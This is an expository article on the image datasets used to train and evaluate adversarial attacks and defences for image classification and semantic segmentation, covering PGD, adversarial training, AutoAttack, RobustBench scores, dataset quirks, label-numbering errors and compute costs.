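# Datasets for Training and Testing Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification and Semantic Segmentation

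## Basic concepts: attacks, labels and robustness scores

An adversarial attack on an image model is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the model give a wrong output. The change is often too faint for a person to see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces the discovery to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed the effect in image classifiers. Researchers have since found the same weakness in models for object detection, object tracking and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel in an image).

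Much of this research relies on seven labelled image datasets. Four have one label per image: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes). Three have a label for each pixel: PASCAL VOC 2012 (everyday objects), Cityscapes (street scenes) and ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes). The choice of dataset affects nearly every result, and a defence that looks strong on one dataset can look weak on another.

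### One label per image, one label per pixel

An image classifier returns a score for each of K classes for the whole image and predicts the class with the highest score. A semantic segmentation model does this for every pixel. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, it returns w × h × K scores. Choosing the highest-scoring class at each pixel produces a map the same size as the image, with one region labeled "road" and another "pedestrian", for example.

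An attacker has to change only one decision to fool a classifier, but a segmentation model makes one decision per pixel, or 262,144 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and a single perturbation has to change as many of them as possible. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) call this a much harder optimisation problem in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*.

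### The attack as an optimisation problem

In the most common setting, the attacker starts from an image x with true label y and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here f is the model, d is the number of values in the image, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the attacker lowers it to 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.30. The second constraint keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

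The attacker uses the loss as a proxy for a wrong prediction, so a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the prediction has failed. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, but the standard benchmarks accept any error. Conventions differ on images that the model gets wrong before any perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that many papers, though not all, require the original prediction to be correct.

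For segmentation, the attacker sums the loss over all pixels and searches for one δ for the whole image. Cross-entropy works badly here because the pixels that the model already misclassifies produce the largest gradients. They dominate the search, so pixels that are still classified correctly have too little influence on δ. Croce, Singh and Hein therefore designed losses that reduce or remove the influence of pixels that are already misclassified.

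The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image has four values and an attacker changes them by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is 0.04 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.05.

These norms permit different kinds of change. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker shift a single value halfway across the range if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each value can move by only about 0.009, or a little over two steps.

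Any cap assumes that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows, as Carlini and colleagues explain. The assumption fails if the cap is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. How small the cap must be depends on the dataset.

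### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δ ← Proj(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)))

The gradient ∇L shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection, Proj, then moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, suppose a value began at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and earlier steps have raised it to 108. Another upward step gives 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of the gradient has changed, the value goes down to 106 instead. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection scales the whole perturbation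 down to length ε if it is longer.

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the model and all its parameters. It is very quick against an undefended model. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier at ε = 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per image. Against defended models, PGD needs thousands of steps to succeed on some images, while on others it cycles between the same few points on the edge of the perturbation budget and will never succeed.

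The number of steps in an attack changes the score. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same defended CIFAR-10 network with different numbers of steps, always at ε = 8/255. The network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has lasted best puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker can find:

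min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack described earlier. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch on CIFAR-10, which takes several times as much computation as standard training.

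Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack, at ε = 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% and 45.8%, with the attack at ε = 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy far less on MNIST, even though its perturbation limit was nearly ten times larger. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

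### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack was poor. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common causes of poor PGD attacks: the fixed step size, and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the model is extremely confident. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

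- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss that compares the score of the true class with that of a chosen rival, and that does not change when the model scales all its scores up or down;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and the model's output scores, without gradients.

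An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. A single attack is not enough. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack on the list and 0.00% under the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one CIFAR-10 defence went from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

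*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) then turned this test into a public leaderboard of the same name, for classifiers only. The organisers exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust. They also invite outsiders to try stronger attacks, and record the lower score if one succeeds.

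RobustBench has four tracks for adversarial attacks, each with a fixed dataset, norm and perturbation budget, and separate leaderboards for natural corruptions such as fog. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts the robust models in each of the four tracks and reports their average clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and average robust accuracy (under AutoAttack).

| Dataset | Norm | Budget ε | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
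|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

In the last two rows, the ImageNet attacker has half the budget of the CIFAR-100 attacker and the averages cover different models, so the scores don't show that ImageNet is easier to defend. For comparison, the undefended CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues list scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

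### Scores for whole images and for pixels

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then makes it misclassify four of those nine, five correct classifications remain and its robust accuracy is 50%. Both scores are calculated over all ten images, so an image the model misclassified before the attack lowers both. Papers about attacks often instead report the fooling rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. If the attacker perturbs only the nine images the model had classified correctly, the fooling rate is four out of nine, or 44%.

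Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true value. Finding the true value would require ruling out every permitted perturbation of every image, which is computationally infeasible for large networks. With the same model, budget and images, a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

The simplest segmentation score is pixel accuracy, the share of scored pixels that the model labels correctly, but common classes dominate it. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated separately for each class. It divides the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class by the number of pixels that either the model or the ground truth assigns to that class, so both missed pixels and false alarms lower the score. The mean over classes is mIoU, which *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) describes as the standard metric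 for the task. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) rates IoU as more informative than pixel accuracy because IoU accounts for false alarms.

A picture of ten pixels is enough to see the difference. Eight are road and two are pedestrian.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | labels all ten pixels road | swaps one road pixel and one pedestrian pixel |
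| Pixel accuracy | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| IoU, road | 8/10 = 80% | 7/9 = 78% |
| IoU, pedestrian | 0/2 = 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| mIoU | 40% | 56% |

Model A has missed the pedestrian, but its pixel accuracy does not reflect this. Pixel accuracy can also understate the damage from an attack. The robust PASCAL VOC model of Croce, Singh and Hein still labelled 71.7% of pixels correctly at ε = 8/255, but its mIoU fell from 75.9% to 34.6%. Researchers usually compute mIoU from pixel counts summed over the whole test set, but some average it image by image, which can give a different result.

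### Three jobs for a dataset

An experiment can use a dataset to create the attack, to train the defended model, or to test the model against the attack.

A white-box attack such as PGD needs only the target model and the image it will alter, but other attacks need training images. An attacker without access to the target can train a surrogate model, build adversarial examples against it, and hope they also fool the target. Computing a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model on most images, also requires a set of images to fit it to.

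Mądry and colleagues measured how much the source of an attack matters, using seven-step PGD against their defended CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 50.0% when they attacked the network directly and 64.2% when they built the attack on a second copy, trained independently in the same way. When they built it on a copy trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the network's 87.3% on unaltered images. All three tests used only CIFAR-10. When the attacker's data, the defender's data and the test images come from different datasets, more factors can affect the result.

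### What has to accompany a robustness figure

In the RobustBench tutorial, Croce and colleagues test a 2019 CIFAR-10 model on 50 images at ℓ∞ 8/255. The model classifies 46 of them (92%) correctly before any attack. Its accuracy falls to 58.0% under an ordinary PGD attack and to 52.0% under a shortened AutoAttack with two of the four components. The leaderboard lists the same model at 59.53%, even though it uses the full, stronger AutoAttack.

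The drop from 58.0% to 52.0% comes from a better attack on the same 50 images. The higher leaderboard figure was measured on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. With only 50 images, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a gap of this size is not unusual.

Sources can also report different robustness scores for the same leading model. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the CIFAR-10 model MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, but the RobustBench package page lists 73.10%. This may be because Bunzel's figure is the AutoAttack score, while RobustBench also records successful outside attacks.

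In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) asked researchers to make claims that others can test, and offered a template that states an accuracy, a norm, a value of ε and the attacker's level of access. The template omits the dataset, the attack and the test images. For the 2019 model, the full statement would be 59.53% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, under white-box AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

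## Choosing a dataset for image classification

The usual datasets for comparing a new method with published ones are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the three on the RobustBench leaderboard. *How Deep Learning Sees the World* (Costa, Roxo and colleagues, 2023) compares the leading results on the same three. Other common datasets have narrower uses. For example, MNIST is good for finding bugs, and GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) is closer to a real application.

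| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Image size | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | came with the original digit collections |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | a retailer's fashion experts |
| SVHN | 10 | 73,257, plus 531,131 easier extras | 26,032 | 32 × 32, colour | paid online workers |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | paid students |
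| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | paid students |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | 64 × 64, colour | taken over from ImageNet |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | paid online workers |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, colour | annotators working from video |

ImageNet-1k is the 1,000-class part of ImageNet that most papers call ImageNet. Its organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret so that nobody could tune a competition entry to them. Researchers therefore score attacks on the validation images, and they do the same with Tiny ImageNet.

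### MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN

MNIST combines two collections of handwritten digits from NIST, the US standards institute, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits are much cleaner, and NIST had intended them for training and the students' digits for testing. *THE MNIST DATABASE* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two collections in equal parts and kept the test writers out of the training set. The first 5,000 test digits still come from the cleaner collection, so an experiment on the first 1,000 uses only the easier digits.

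Simple methods do well on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues list test errors from 12% for a linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. Because the images are small and small networks can classify them, debugging an attack on MNIST takes little compute. The dataset also suits formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction. The computation this requires grows quickly with the size of the network, so it helps that an MNIST image has only 784 values.

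A good robustness score on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on other datasets. The original scans were pure black and white, and resizing added grey only at the edges of the strokes, so most pixel values are at or near 0 or 1. A model that rounds every value at 0.5 removes a perturbation of 0.3 from nearly all of them. Rounding would destroy much of the detail in a colour photograph, whose values are spread over the whole range.

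Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but is harder to classify. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, made it by shrinking product photographs from the online retailer Zalando to 28 by 28 pixels and converting them to greyscale. Zalando's fashion experts assigned each product to one of ten types, and a separate team reviewed the labels. T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts look alike at this size. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) reports that the same small convolutional network design reached 98.39% accuracy when trained on MNIST but 91.20% when trained on Fashion-MNIST.

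Fashion-MNIST is a convenient second check after MNIST because switching requires only a new download address. Its images are still much simpler than typical photographs. Each shows one centred object on a blank background, and Xiao and colleagues left out white products because they barely stood out against it.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) is another digit dataset, made from colour photographs of buildings. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues ran a detector over Google Street View images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then removed the false detections and transcribed the digits. The images have the same dimensions as CIFAR-10's, so the same networks can take either as input.

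Some SVHN digits are hard to read before any attack. The digits were between 9 and 403 pixels tall in the original photographs, and enlarging a 9-pixel digit blurs it. Netzer and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 98.0%. Of the digits their best model misread, they could read 82% of those up to 25 pixels tall and all of those above 75 pixels.

SVHN's classes are also uneven. Ones make up 5,099 of the 26,032 test digits and nines only 1,595. A model that answers "1" to every image would have 19.6% robust accuracy, because no attack can change its answer. The same kind of model would get 10% on CIFAR-10. A paper that uses SVHN needs to state whether the model trained on the 531,131 extra digits.

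### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures found with search engines, each roughly labeled with its search word. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton paid students to remove pictures that did not match their class. The students also rejected line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects. The researchers checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates.

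The CIFAR-10 classes do not overlap. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. This is useful in attack research because a changed prediction on a correctly classified image is almost always a real error.

CIFAR-10 is the usual choice for adversarial training with limited compute because it has a manageable number of small images. RobustBench also lists more robust models for it than for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet combined. However, the dataset is less realistic because a bird in a 32 × 32 image may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a model can confuse each image's class with only nine incorrect classes.

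CIFAR-100 has the same image size and total number of images as CIFAR-10 but divides the images among 100 classes. A model therefore gets 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, with almost the same amount of computation. This makes the dataset a good test of methods for handling many classes with little data for each.

Robust models lose more accuracy on unaltered images with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both datasets. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 14.0 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure is rough because only ten models had an exact match.

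Results for single classes are imprecise too. With 100 test images per class, the standard error of one class's robust accuracy can reach five percentage points, so the gap in robust accuracy between foxes and raccoons must be large before a claim that an attack works better on one of them is credible.

### ImageNet-1k and Tiny ImageNet

ImageNet contains about 14.2 million images arranged by WordNet, a dictionary that groups nouns with the same meaning into sets ("synsets") and orders them from general to specific. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of these sets. To build the data, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues searched for images of each class in several languages, then asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each picture contained the object (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

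Workers disagreed more about some classes than others. Confirming that a picture shows a Burmese cat might take five votes, while confirming that it shows a cat takes far fewer. The team therefore collected at least ten votes on a sample from every class and used them to decide how much agreement to require for that class. When the team later checked 1,500 test images by hand, it found five wrong labels.

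The 1,000 classes have stayed the same since 2012. No class contains another, so the list has "whippet" but no general "dog" class. It includes 120 dog breeds, and an attacker can often succeed by making the model mistake one breed for a similar one.

Models have little room left to improve on the ImageNet competition's unaltered images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the classification track ended, while a trained person's error rate is about 5%. These figures count an answer as correct if the right label is among the top five guesses. Models under attack still make far more errors.

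ImageNet-1k is the best of these datasets for claims about ordinary photographs. Its images have realistic resolution and cluttered backgrounds, and many trained models are available to attack. Experiments on it take a lot of computing time, however, and its class sizes are slightly uneven, from 732 to 1,300 training images each.

Tiny ImageNet, built for a challenge in a Stanford University course, is a substitute for ImageNet that needs less computation. It has 200 of ImageNet's classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class. Olympus' software documentation, *Tiny ImageNet*, notes that the test images have no public labels. A researcher who both tunes and scores a defence on the validation images will get an inflated score. Setting aside some training images for tuning avoids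 this.

Tiny ImageNet works well as a step between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k. It has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and four times as many pixels per image. But shrinking a photograph to 64 × 64 pixels removes much of the fine detail that makes full ImageNet realistic.

### GTSRB, an applied case

Traffic signs make the danger of an attack easy to understand, because a car may not stop if its model misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains images of 43 kinds of sign, which Johannes Stallkamp and colleagues cropped from video recorded on the road. The images vary in size, lighting and sharpness much as they would from a car's camera.

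GTSRB's images come from video, with about 30 pictures of each physical sign taken as the car approached it. If a researcher shuffles the training pictures and sets some aside for validation, nearly identical frames of the same sign end up in both sets, and the validation score will be too high. To avoid this, all the pictures of a sign should go in the same set.

GTSRB suits a study of sign recognition, and a small network can learn it. It is less useful for comparing general-purpose defences because RobustBench has no track for it, and researchers resize its images in different ways, so two papers that both use GTSRB may attack different inputs. Signs also have standard shapes and colours, unlike cats or chairs. A pixel-level attack on a cropped image assumes the attacker can alter the camera's data, rather than put a sticker on the sign.

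### How label files number the classes

All eight datasets can supply one integer class label per image. Scoring software checks whether that integer equals the position of the model's highest class score. The numbering is arbitrary, so the model and the label file have to list the classes in the same order.

In MNIST, each label matches its digit, so the digit 7 has label 7. The original SVHN files do the same for the digits 1 to 9 but give zero the label 10, according to Stanford University's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*. A model with ten outputs numbered from 0 has no output 10. The SVHN version from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has a label field with ten classes, so zero needs a different label there.

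Each CIFAR-100 image has a "fine" label, which is one of 100 classes, and a "coarse" label, which is one of 20 groups of five classes. For example, maple, oak, palm, pine and willow form the group "trees". Robustness papers normally use fine labels. Scores on coarse labels will be higher, because an attack that changes a prediction from maple to oak still leaves the coarse label correct.

The binary version of CIFAR-100 stores each image's coarse label before its fine label. A program written for CIFAR-10 expects a single label byte, so it can easily read the coarse label as the fine one. For example, an apple has fine label 0 and coarse label 4, for "fruit and vegetables". Fine label 4 means "beaver", so the program would label the apple a beaver and count a model's correct answer, 0, as an error.

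ImageNet identifies each class by its WordNet identifier, such as n02119789 for the kit fox. Most published models number the classes from 0 in alphabetical order of these identifiers, so tench is 0 and kit fox is 278. The 2012 competition files number them from 1 in a different order, in which kit fox is 1.

This difference can produce a perfect attack that does nothing. Suppose a researcher downloads a model that uses the alphabetical order and tests it with labels from the competition file:

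1. The model sees a kit fox and correctly answers 278.
2. The label file contains 1, which the model's numbering assigns to goldfish.
3. PGD tries to make "goldfish" less likely. The model already considers goldfish very unlikely, so the attack has little reason to change the "kit fox" score.
4. The model answers 278 again. Because 278 is not 1, the program counts a successful attack.

With 1,000 scrambled classes, the program would report a fooling rate of nearly 100%, and almost the same rate with ε set to 0, when there is no attack.

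Partial label mismatches are harder to notice. Suppose a model learned SVHN with zero as label 0, but the test program reads the original files, which label zero as 10. Only the 1,744 zeros, 6.7% of the test set, would have the wrong label. A model with 96% clean accuracy would appear to have about 89%, so it might just seem slightly weak. The attack would seem to work unusually well on zeros.

Folder names can cause the same problem. Some copies of GTSRB store each class in a folder named 0 to 42. A loader that sorts the names as text gets 0, 1, 10, 11 and so on, so it gives class 10 the index 2. Every class except 0 and 1 gets a new number. The renumbering does no harm if the same loader prepared the training data, but it invalidates a test of someone else's model.

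Tiny ImageNet labels can't be compared directly with the output of a 1,000-class model. Galilai Group's *Tiny ImageNet* describes the labels as either integers from 0 to 199 or text identifiers, depending on the software that built the copy. When the identifiers are sorted alphabetically, goldfish is class 0 in Tiny ImageNet but class 1 in ImageNet-1k.

Two checks catch nearly all of these mistakes. First, before the attack, the researcher should measure clean accuracy with the same program that will score the attack, and compare it with the published figure, both overall and for each class. Second, the program should count an image as fooled only if the model classified it correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

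### One label for a picture of several objects

An ImageNet photograph may show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes, but its label names only one. Russakovsky and colleagues wanted variety, so they told workers to accept a picture that contained the object even if the scene was cluttered. The low error rate they found means that the labeled object is nearly always present, but objects from other classes may be present too.

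The original competition accepted several guesses per image to allow for images that contain more than one object. RobustBench uses top-1 scoring, in which only the highest-scoring class counts. If an image labeled "mouse" also contains a keyboard, an attack that changes the answer from "mouse" to "keyboard" still succeeds. Top-5 scoring would require the attacker to push "mouse" out of the first five answers, which is harder.

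CIFAR-10 has much less of this ambiguity because the students who labeled it rejected pictures with competing objects. A successful attack on ImageNet is therefore more likely to change the prediction to another object that is actually in the picture. It helps to report how often this happens, although doing so requires extra labels.

### Terms of use

A dataset that anyone can download may still have restrictions on its use. Xiao and colleagues describe Fashion-MNIST's licence as permissive, but Stanford University offers the full SVHN images for non-commercial use only. ImageNet data is free to researchers for non-commercial use, according to *Tiny Imagenet(Stanford CS231N)* (2024), a data-repository record from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A company that plans to train a product on ImageNet or SVHN needs legal advice first.

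The licensing of the older datasets is less clear. A description of MNIST on GitHub names Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes as the copyright holders and NIST's collections as the source. For CIFAR-10, the University of Waikato lists the licence as "Unclear". Krizhevsky asks users to cite the technical report, but many different people took the photographs, which came from search engines.

CIFAR also has an ethical problem. According to UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10*, the larger Tiny Images collection was retracted because of sensitive content, and CIFAR-10 may contain such material too. Researchers still use both CIFAR datasets widely.

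### The cost of one epoch

An epoch uses every training image once. In ordinary training, each image needs two passes through the model, a forward pass to compute the prediction and a backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs 22 passes per image, because each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and updating the model on the finished adversarial example takes one more of each.

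The table shows how this applies to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet-1k at 224 × 224, which Pan and Zufelt give as the standard crop size for many ImageNet networks.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 | 25.6 |
| Passes per image | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Passes per epoch | 1.1 million | 28.2 million | 25.6 |
| Pixels per image | 1,024 | 50,176 | 49 |
| Pixels processed per epoch | 1.13 billion | 1.41 trillion | 1,256 |

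If the same network processed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without first shrinking the larger ImageNet images, computing time would rise roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. An epoch that takes five minutes on CIFAR-10 would then take more than four days on ImageNet.

In practice, people use different networks for the two datasets, so the gap can be much smaller. WideResNet-28-10, a popular network for CIFAR-10, performs about 5.2 billion multiplications on each 32 × 32 image. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, performs about 4.1 billion on each 224 × 224 image, because its first layers quickly reduce the resolution. With these two networks, one ImageNet epoch takes about 20 times as much computation as one CIFAR-10 epoch. The five minutes would become about an hour and forty minutes on equally efficient hardware.

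Memory requirements further widen the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A network has to store its intermediate results until the backward pass, and these are usually larger for larger images, so fewer images fit on a graphics card at once. Researchers also rarely train just one model. Comparing five settings with three random starts each takes 15 full runs, which is realistic for many university groups on CIFAR-10 but very expensive on ImageNet.

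### Reduced versions of ImageNet

Many researchers use part of ImageNet to save time. Imagenette, from the teaching organisation fast.ai, has 9,469 training images in ten classes that are easy to tell apart, including a church, a golf ball and a parachute. At 224 × 224, the adversarial training epoch described earlier processes about 10.5 billion pixels on Imagenette, less than a hundredth of the full ImageNet figure. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes and needs about a tenth of the computation of the full set. It has no single official class list, so two papers may use the name for different classes.

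Tiny ImageNet is the best-known 200-class subset of ImageNet, and its training set has about eight times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's. Other 200-class subsets keep the images at full size, so "ImageNet with 200 classes" doesn't identify which dataset was used. A paper should list the WordNet identifiers of the classes and the image size.

Researchers still regularly use these subsets for work that involves repeated attacks. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) study dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. Their method runs an attack repeatedly while it creates the images. In tests on both CIFAR datasets, Tiny ImageNet and several ImageNet-1k subsets, robust accuracy was 2.8% higher on average than with earlier robust distillation methods. This is a fair use of subsets as long as the competing methods are tested on the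 same classes and with the same attacks.

But a score on a subset is not comparable to a score on full ImageNet. The first reason is that fewer classes give the attacker fewer wrong answers to target. A prediction is robust if the true class scores higher than every other class under every allowed perturbation. Removing other classes can't make this condition harder to meet, so if a researcher keeps the same model and images but ignores 900 of the 1,000 outputs, robust accuracy will rise or stay the same.

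The same attack on the same photograph can succeed on ImageNet but fail on Imagenette, which leaves out many similar classes. Suppose a model gives a photograph of an English springer spaniel a score of 9.0 for the correct breed, 8.6 for Welsh springer spaniel and 2.0 for golf ball. An attack lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises each of the others by 0.5. The full ImageNet model now misclassifies the dog as a Welsh springer, with a score of 9.1 against 8.5 for the correct breed. Imagenette includes English springers but no other dogs, so of the two wrong classes only golf ball remains, and the attack fails because its score of 2.5 is still well below 8.5.

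The choice of classes matters as well as their number. A classifier for ten breeds of terrier would be far harder to defend than one for Imagenette's ten classes, even though random guessing gives 10% accuracy in both cases. Imagenette also has fewer than 1% as many training images as full ImageNet, which can lower a model's score. Its easily distinguished classes have the opposite effect, and there is no general formula for converting an Imagenette score into an ImageNet score.

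When a model trained on all 1,000 classes is tested on a subset, the researcher can allow predictions from all 1,000 classes or only from those in the subset. The second option gives an equal or higher score, so papers should state which they used. A researcher who can train only on a subset can still make a useful comparison by retraining the older methods on the same images, with the same network and attack.

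## Choosing a dataset for semantic segmentation and reading its labels

Researchers who attack segmentation models mostly use PASCAL VOC 2012, Cityscapes and ADE20K. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tested 76 trained segmentation models under attacks and under corruptions such as fog and blur, used these three datasets because they are the most common.

| Dataset | Scenes | Scored classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images (labels withheld) | Image size |
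|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | everyday photographs | 20, plus background | 1,464, or 10,582 when enlarged | 1,449 | 1,456 | varies, often 500 pixels on the longer side |
| Cityscapes | streets, seen from a car | 19 | 2,975 | 500 | 1,525 | 2048 × 1024 |
| ADE20K | indoor and outdoor | 150 | 20,210 | 2,000 | 3,000 | varies |

### PASCAL VOC 2012 and its enlarged training set

PASCAL VOC was a yearly competition, held until 2012, in recognising objects in photographs from Flickr. Its 20 classes are people, six kinds of animal, seven kinds of vehicle and six household objects, such as sofas and bottles. Everything else, including sky, walls and animals such as elephants, is labelled as background.

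Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that Mechanical Turk workers could reliably tell whether a photograph contained a bus or a dining table, which helped the organisers find examples of rare classes. The boxes these workers drew around objects were not good enough, so trained annotators drew them instead, and a second annotator checked each image. Outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it, which helps explain why only 2,913 of the 11,540 training and validation images have pixel labels.

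The official documentation, Everingham and Winn's *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (2012), divides the 2,913 images into 1,464 for training and 1,449 for validation. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an attack on segmentation models, lists 1,499 validation images. This is almost certainly a typing error, because 1,464 and 1,499 add up to 2,963, not 2,913.

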